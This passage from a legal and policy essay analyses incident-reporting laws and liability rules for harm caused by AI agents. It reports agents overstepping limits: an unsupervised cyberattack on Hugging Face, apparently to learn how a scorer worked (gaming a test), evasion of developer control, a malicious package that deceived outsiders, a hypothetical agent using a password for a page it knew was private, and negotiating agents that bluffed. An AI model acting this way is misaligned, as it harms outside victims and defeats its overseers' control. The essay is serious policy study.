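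The remaining requirement is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest to satisfy, because an attack that injured nobody and cost relatively little falls far short of mass casualties. However, the agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. The state's answer was reasonable on 10 August, but later evidence makes it more doubtful. The office does not seem to have changed its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

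The table shows how each definition would apply to the three sets of incidents, regardless of when the laws took effect. This assumes that every model passed the 10²⁶ threshold, which is uncertain.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Unclear, though California says no: "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Not reportable: no known deception "against the frontier developer" | Not reportable: no injury and no known deception of OpenAI |
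| RAISE Act as first signed | Probably reportable: "other than at the request of a user" | Unclear: "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk | Unclear: "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Not reportable: not a "high-risk" system | Not reportable: not a "high-risk" system | Not reportable: not a "high-risk" system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Unclear: kind of harm, and whether the model was on the market | Unclear: kind of harm, and whether the model was on the market | Not reportable: experimental model, no qualifying harm known |

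Anthropic's models tried to deceive people outside the company, for example with Mythos 5's malicious package, but SB 53 covers only deception of the developer. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, Anthropic could have argued that its staff had asked the models to hack and that the models had merely attacked the wrong target.

The European entries are uncertain partly because the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents each involved both released and unreleased models.

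The category of harm most likely to apply is a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, since it has no minimum number of victims. If the user records that Opus 4.7 downloaded included Europeans' personal data, a regulator might argue that the download qualified. That argument looks weaker in the Medicare case, where the agent seems to have taken program files and aggregate statistics from a portal in Australia.

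### Attempts to widen the duty

Arnold and Llerena object that these laws require a company to know too much before it has to report. A company may need a long investigation to find out whether its model deceived it or has become more dangerous, and the purpose of a report is to start such an investigation. They would still require reports of deception and loss of control, but would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking, or that reveal a failure of the company's safeguards.

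The state could receive many trivial reports, but that seems tolerable when a report consists of little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Vague words like "deceptive" would be easier to defend in a law with heavier consequences, where a narrow trigger protects companies from punishment for ordinary bugs.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also signed two bills on independent AI audits, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts among the session's most discussed. In November, *Trust but Verify*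 (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California still had to achieve.

In Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about incidents such as a model attempting to evade human oversight, PYMNTS reports. "Attempting" is another word that implies purpose, and it would cover a model that tried and failed. A different bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace all three states' incident-reporting rules with federal ones, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

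### What a report does for the victim

If a large developer fails to report an incident in California, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. New York allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. None of this money is meant for the victim. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the attack on Hugging Face and had failed to, Hugging Face would still have needed a separate claim to recover its costs.

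The report doesn't go to the victim either. California may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. Services Australia heard about the Medicare breach almost a month after OpenAI's security team wrote it up, and would not have heard any sooner under SB 53.

Both states leave other legal claims intact. New York's act creates no right for private parties to sue over violations, and it leaves developers free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer might argue that the model's own choice is such a "factor", but the provision doesn't require a court to agree.

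A report could help a victim indirectly. The developer has to explain why the incident qualifies, and a company that has told the state its model deceived it would struggle to call the next such incident unforeseeable. The victim could use the report as evidence of negligence if a court ordered the company to hand it over. This risk also gives companies a reason to read the definitions narrowly. The victim would still have to prove negligence, a defective product or a broken contract, just as they would without the reporting law.

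## Proposals for who should answer for an agent's act

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to decide who should pay for the harm when an agent does what it was told not to do, which incident-reporting laws don't settle. Most of the proposals would hold people or companies liable rather than the agent, but they disagree about which ones. The proposals matter most in cases where nobody was careless.

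### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should apply objective standards to AI. Such standards compare people's actions with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever they were thinking at the time. In Ayres and Balkin's view, today's programs don't have intentions as humans do, so a rule that depends on intention might leave nobody liable. They would instead treat a program as a risky agent working for people, and require reasonable care from whoever designs, hosts or uses it.

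The guiding principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. If a human in the job would owe the highest level of care, as a trustee does, the company still owes it when software does the job. Where a rule requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people behind the program acted reasonably. The timber association would then have to show that the developer tested the model too little or that the research firm should have restricted the browser, but it would not need to find anyone who knew about the login.

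Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that one reason for subjective standards, which consider the defendant's state of mind, doesn't apply to software. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state could not convict a man of making threats unless he had at least consciously disregarded the risk that people would find his messages threatening. Without that protection, people unsure of what counted as a threat might keep quiet. Ayres and Balkin point out that software has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

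But the punishment would fall on people, and fear of it can make them cautious. If Congress rewrote the CFAA so that unreasonable deployment was enough for a conviction, an engineer could be convicted for misjudging a sandbox, and some useful safety tests would probably never happen. Ayres and Balkin's examples are defamation and copyright, where the loser usually pays money, so the proposal is much easier to accept there than in criminal law.

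Victims would also struggle to prove carelessness, since they can't see how the model was trained. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for general-purpose models but suggests easing this burden. When a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, courts should let the victim's case go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan also wants developers to owe a duty of care in such cases even if the harm is purely financial or emotional, although negligence law often recognises no duty for such harm.

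Under this rule, evidence that an agent recognized a limit would help the plaintiff. If the timber agent wrote that the page was off limits and then logged in, its act would resemble a break-in, and the association's case would go to the jury. If the agent thought the page was public, the association might need more evidence. One risk is that developers would prefer models that don't write down that they've recognized a limit.

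### Ascribing intent to the agent

Gervais and Nay, who would have courts treat some machine conduct as intentional, criticize Ayres and Balkin for insisting that responsibility must always go back to a human because software has no mental states. The two proposals are closer than that suggests. Ayres and Balkin would also presume, where necessary, that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and Gervais and Nay also want humans to pay. Gervais and Nay differ mainly in wanting courts to look closely at how the agent behaves. They list five factors:

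- how far the agent chose its own methods without human control
- whether it kept pursuing its goal past obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to make people rely on it
- whether anybody can explain what it did
- whether it worked in a high-risk setting, such as finance or with children

Gervais and Nay support the first two factors with experiments. In the server-building trials, they varied the order and severity of the failures at random. The agent finished most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because small repairs were useless and it had to start again with a different approach, sometimes in another programming language. In several trials counted as giving up, the agent had written complete code that could not run in the damaged environment.

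The second experiment consisted of 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. One agent had to minimize cost, keep its options open and get access to the source code. The other had to maximize revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template contract, and they could exchange only a limited number of messages. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds, and the contracts contained terms that were not in the instructions.

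The agents also bluffed, claiming budget ceilings and cost constraints that their instructions did not mention. A human agent's misrepresentation generally binds the principal if it falls within the agent's authority, and Gervais and Nay think companies should expect to be bound by their software agents in the same way. The bluffing is useful evidence about foreseeability, because a company that sends such an agent to negotiate has reason to expect it to bluff. It is weaker evidence about knowing scope violations, since nobody had told the agents to be truthful.

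The five factors have a similar gap, because none covers whether the agent recognized a limit. The timber agent would score the same on persistence whether or not it knew the page was private. Opacity is also a strange sign of intent, since a system doesn't become more purposeful when its makers can't explain it. Opacity makes more sense as a reason to hold missing evidence against the company that controls the system, which Gervais and Nay also propose.

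They anticipate the objection that ascribing intent to software in effect makes it a person. They reply that a finding of intent in a tort case would not apply in criminal law or give the agent any rights, and that a human or company would still bear the liability. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), for example, a federal appeals court treated an algorithm's selection of videos as TikTok's own expression without giving the algorithm any legal status.

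Insurance poses a more practical difficulty, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured intended. A victim who persuades a court to call the login intentional might therefore win a judgment that the company's insurer refuses to pay. A court could avoid this by ascribing intent for the tort claim but not for the policy. That would fit Gervais and Nay's approach, though insurers would surely contest it.

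Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* uses the agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. It treats the agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would then draw a diagram of who caused what and divide the blame among the developer, anyone who adapted the model, the deployer and the user.

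In their example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Under current law, the user can say that the request was lawful and general, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool. A court using the diagram would ask whether CreatorBot could have predicted the infringement, which safeguard should have stopped the smaller agents, and who left it out.

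The question about safeguards is useful because people choose them. The proxy for intent is less convincing because every useful agent pursues goals, including agents that respect limits. The timber agent's persistence suggests that its developer wanted a persistent product, not that the developer wanted a break-in. Mukherjee and Chang offer their framework as a way to organize evidence, so it could help a negligence claim without establishing the intent that the CFAA requires.

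### Treating the agent as an employee

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the usual American rule on vicarious liability. An employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment, which covers assigned work and any course of conduct subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside the scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend "to serve any purpose of the employer".

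An employee who uses forbidden means to pursue an assigned goal usually remains within the scope of employment. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company*, an English case of 1862, a company had ordered its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned it. The company was liable because he was competing for passengers on its behalf. If written orders were enough to prevent liability, any employer could escape it by forbidding carelessness.

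The human timber assistant is in the same position as the driver. He broke an instruction, but he did it to finish the firm's report. Employees owe their duty to obey lawful instructions to their employer, so the breach gives the firm a claim against the assistant but doesn't reduce any claim the association has.

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) proposed applying this rule to AI by analogy. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues more generally that existing tort doctrines and liability insurance can cope with AI. The appeal of extending the rule is that a firm's liability would be the same whether it used a person or a program.

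The rule doesn't currently apply to software. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act, and it treats an employee as a kind of agent. Its official commentary describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. The UK taskforce's objection that a program can't itself be liable applies here too. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who runs a startup with a team of AI agents. One agent scrapes websites, perhaps in breach of the sites' terms, and another prepares sales forecasts that may be fraudulent. Kolt considers it challenging to hold the founder vicariously liable for such acts, even though they might be wrongs if a human did them.

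A legislature could solve the problem of personhood with a one-sentence statute making a business liable for an agent's act whenever it would have been liable for an employee's. The legislature would then have to decide what counts as the agent's job. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is sent to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. Treating the fraud as part of the job would stretch the doctrine of employer liability a long way. *Acting with AI* (2026) compares what it calls "autonomous drift" to the old distinction between a detour, where an employee strays a little from the job, and a frolic, where he pursues his own business. It applies strict product liability to drift as well.

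One reply is that the exception for frolics exists because employees have private lives. An employer shouldn't pay for what a driver does on his way to see a friend, but a software agent has no private life, and everything it does during a task results from somebody's decision to run it. This is a good reason to drop the exception for agents, but liability for everything an agent does would be strict liability, and the comparison with employees would then add little.

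The scope test is awkward to apply to the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI assigned the hacking tasks, but many of the agents seem to have broken in to learn how the scorer worked. A human candidate who burgles an examiner's office isn't serving the examiner's purposes. OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents acted outside the scope of their work, even though it had told them to solve the tasks and they were still trying to pass.

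Ramakrishnan raises two further objections concerning developers. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, the model no longer works on the developer's behalf, so a victim has no vicarious liability claim against the developer, even if it released the model carelessly. Negligence is also hard to define for software. If a model wrongly identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible, a court might have to determine whether the model invented the answer or took it from a reference database, and whether relying on the database was reasonable. The second problem is smaller for knowing scope violations, because most people would agree that a human who used the password did something wrong.

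### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

A company that blasts rock with explosives generally has to pay for the damage even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Under the usual test, the activity must be uncommon and must carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to treat the training and deployment of advanced AI this way. Weil argues that if judges accept that such systems pose a significant risk of human extinction, the reasons for the doctrine justify applying it to them, although applying it to software would extend it considerably. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with Weil, explains that the approach is appealing because liability grows with the danger a company creates and legislators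 don't have to foresee each new technology. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance and allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

This form of strict liability would cover few of the cases here. Wiping a database or entering a members' page doesn't cause physical harm in the ordinary sense, and browsing agents may soon be in common use if they aren't already. Weil's main concern is a much larger disaster. To help the timber association, a legislature would have to extend strict liability to financial loss from intrusions.

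Gervais and Nay mention the law of animals as another legal model. Owners are often strictly liable for an animal they know to be dangerous, whatever the animal intended. A similar rule would make a developer liable for every password its model misused once the developer knew that the model did this. The drawback is that a developer that never tested its model would never know, and so would escape liability under the rule.

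### A developer's incentives in numbers

Economists have long compared strict liability with negligence by working out which precautions a company would choose under each. As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer sells a browsing agent that, without precautions, would cause $10 million of damage to outsiders every year.

| Precautions | Yearly cost of precautions | Remaining damage | Total cost |
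|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Block logins to unapproved sites | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| Block logins and monitor the agent's reasoning | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Have a person approve every step | $9 million | $0 | $9 million |

The third option is best for society because its total cost is lowest. It still leaves some damage, which seems realistic. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect, so some harm is inevitable.

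If courts work perfectly, both rules lead the developer to choose the third option. Under negligence, a court would require blocking and monitoring. The developer would spend $3 million on them and owe nothing, whereas if it took any cheaper precaution, it would also have to pay for the damage. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for both precautions and damage whatever it did, so it would choose the option with the lowest total, $4 million. The rules differ only in who bears the remaining $1 million of damage, which falls on the victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability.

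Now suppose the judges don't know that monitoring is practical and consider blocking alone reasonable. Under negligence, the developer can spend $1 million, owe nothing and leave the victims with $4 million of damage. Under strict liability, the developer would still choose monitoring, because it saves $1 million overall. This is the best argument for strict liability in a field where the developer understands the precautions much better than any court.

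The rules also affect whether the developer sells the agent. If the agent earns $3.5 million a year before these costs, the developer makes $500,000 under negligence and loses $500,000 under strict liability. Withdrawing the agent under strict liability looks right if the developer's earnings reflect the agent's full value. But if other people gain a further $2 million that the developer can't charge for, society is $1.5 million better off with the agent on sale. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it accounts better for such benefits.

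Strict liability also works less well if victims can't find out who harmed them. If they trace only half the damage to the developer, blocking alone costs it $3 million and blocking with monitoring costs $3.5 million, so it drops the monitoring. Often only the developer knows that its agent caused the harm. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI reviewed its own records and told the agency. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that regulators or independent experts need to check on developers in advance.

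The argument for compulsory insurance is that a company has too little financial reason to prevent harm it couldn't pay for. Suppose a developer with $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, and a precaution costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would save society an average of $25 million a year but the developer only $500,000, because the developer can't lose more than it has. With $20 billion of compulsory cover, the precaution would cut the insurer's expected payout from $20 million to $10 million a year. If premiums fell by the same amount, the developer would save $10 million a year in premiums by spending $5 million on the precaution.

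Insurers would need to judge the risk of a disaster that has never happened, which is difficult. They might also refuse to provide that much cover, and the worst catastrophes would exceed any policy. Weil's punitive damages are meant to help by charging a company for the risk it took when it was lucky and caused only a small accident. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more work on combining different approaches, which seems sensible because each fails under different conditions.

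### Punishing the agent or making it a person

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), consider what to do when an AI does something that would be a crime for a human and no person is culpable. They build a serious case for convicting the AI. Courts already punish corporations, which have no minds of their own, and some offences require no guilty state of mind. A conviction could express public condemnation on the victims' behalf. It might also deter developers and owners, who would lose money if a court ordered them to destroy or retrain a valuable system.

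Abbott and Sarch nevertheless reject the idea, because it would require radical changes to the law and could have serious drawbacks. For instance, people might conclude that an entity capable of guilt should also have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to humans, perhaps with wider civil liability. Most of the deterrence they describe works through humans, and fining the developer would achieve it more directly.

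The analogy with corporations is also weaker than it looks. A fine takes money from a corporation's shareholders, and its managers may lose their jobs. An agent has no money, and deleting one copy of a model leaves the others running.

Krook also finds punishing AI impractical and would create new offences for people. Users would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be an offence requiring intent. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. The offence of bypassing safeguards is easy to defend. Strict liability for users could be harsh, because the timber analyst might be convicted for requesting a lawful report once it was common knowledge that agents misuse passwords.

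Personhood might also serve a purely civil purpose by giving victims something to sue. *Operational Agency* describes a Roman precedent. A slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but only up to the fund's value for those that merely concerned the fund. A law could similarly register each agent with a sum of money or an insurance policy that victims could claim against. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission did not propose one.

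The danger is that the fund would be too small and the company behind the agent would be shielded from liability. According to Gervais and Nay, several American states already allow an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A business could put a risky agent in a company that holds $10,000. Courts sometimes make owners pay the debts of such shells, but seeking such a ruling is expensive and the outcome is uncertain.

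Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood for agents is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. For two thousand years, corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and other nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders, whom courts can find, question, prosecute and replace. An agent could become a legal person without such an officeholder. Supporters of personhood could propose requiring a responsible human officer for every registered agent, which would help, but the officer could have the same duties without the agent being a person.

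### What California's AB 316 changes

California has adopted a more modest rule, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Air Canada made a similar argument in British Columbia after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. It called the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but in 2024 a tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) used this case as its example of the defence that the law bars, and acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with such an argument.

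Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments to the California Legislature's *AB 316* on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The final text allows any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

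In the timber case, the developer could not argue that the agent is to blame because it chose to log in. It could still argue that thousands of tests had never shown such behaviour (foreseeability), that the association would have hired its consultant anyway (causation), or that the research firm had turned off a safeguard (comparative fault). The banned defence may be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones in practice. "The agent did this on its own" and "nobody could have predicted this" rely on much the same evidence, but the second can still defeat a negligence claim.

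The ban probably also means that a jury can't assign part of the blame to the agent. Calling the agent an "entity", as Air Canada did, would bring back the argument that the law excludes. The whole loss therefore has to be divided among people and companies, or stay with the victim. AB 316 gives victims no new claim, and they must still prove every element of an existing one. It covers only suits by a plaintiff, so it doesn't help a prosecutor under the CFAA, even one who can show recklessness.

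### Dividing one loss

Suppose the timber association has to spend $100,000 to investigate the login and reset every member's password. The developer had found in testing that the model sometimes used passwords it found, so the developer told customers to require human approval before any login. The developer could have blocked such logins by default but did not. The research firm turned off the approval step to save time and let the agent submit any form on any website. The analyst asked for an ordinary report.

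The table shows who would pay the association under each rule if a court allowed recovery for financial loss and a jury found the firm 70% at fault and the developer 30%. These are the payments before the companies make claims against each other.

| Rule | Developer | Research firm | Analyst | Left with the association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective standards | $30,000 | $70,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Ascribed intent | $30,000 | $70,000, perhaps with punitive damages | $0 | $0 |
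| Employer-style liability | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Strict liability for developers | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Agent as a person with a $10,000 fund | $0 | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |

The results in the first two rows could easily be different. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. Developers shape the model's behaviour, deployers choose its safeguards and who can use it, and users decide how far to rely on it. That supports assigning a large share to the firm, because it gave the agent more permission than the job needed and ignored a specific warning. A jury might still put more blame on the developer, because the developer knew about the problem and left the fix to its customers. In California, each party at fault is generally liable for the whole economic loss, so the association could collect all $100,000 from either company and leave the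 two companies to settle their shares.

Employer-style liability makes the firm pay whether or not it gave the agent excessive permissions. The permissions matter if the firm later asks the developer to contribute, and its claim would be weak because it switched off the approval step. Under strict liability, the developer pays first, and it or its insurer would have a fairly strong case for recovering money from the firm. If the law didn't allow that claim, the firm would have little reason to be careful with permissions, and the developer would probably raise its prices or refuse to let customers turn off the approval step.

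Now suppose the firm had kept the approval step on and allowed logins only to sites it subscribed to, and the developer had tested the model thoroughly and found nothing. The agent gets in anyway, through a flaw that neither company could have known about. Under objective standards the association would recover nothing, because nobody was careless, and AB 316 does not change that. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal the association could take its case to a jury, but the developer could defend itself with its test records. Under ascribed intent the association might still recover money, depending on which company the court attributes the intent to. The firm would pay in full under employer-style liability, and the developer would pay in full under strict liability.

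The analyst pays nothing in either version, which seems right for someone who made a lawful request and had no say over the permissions. If the analyst had read the agent's note about the members' page and told it to carry on, the analyst would be personally at fault, and the firm would be liable under the ordinary rule for a human employee's act.
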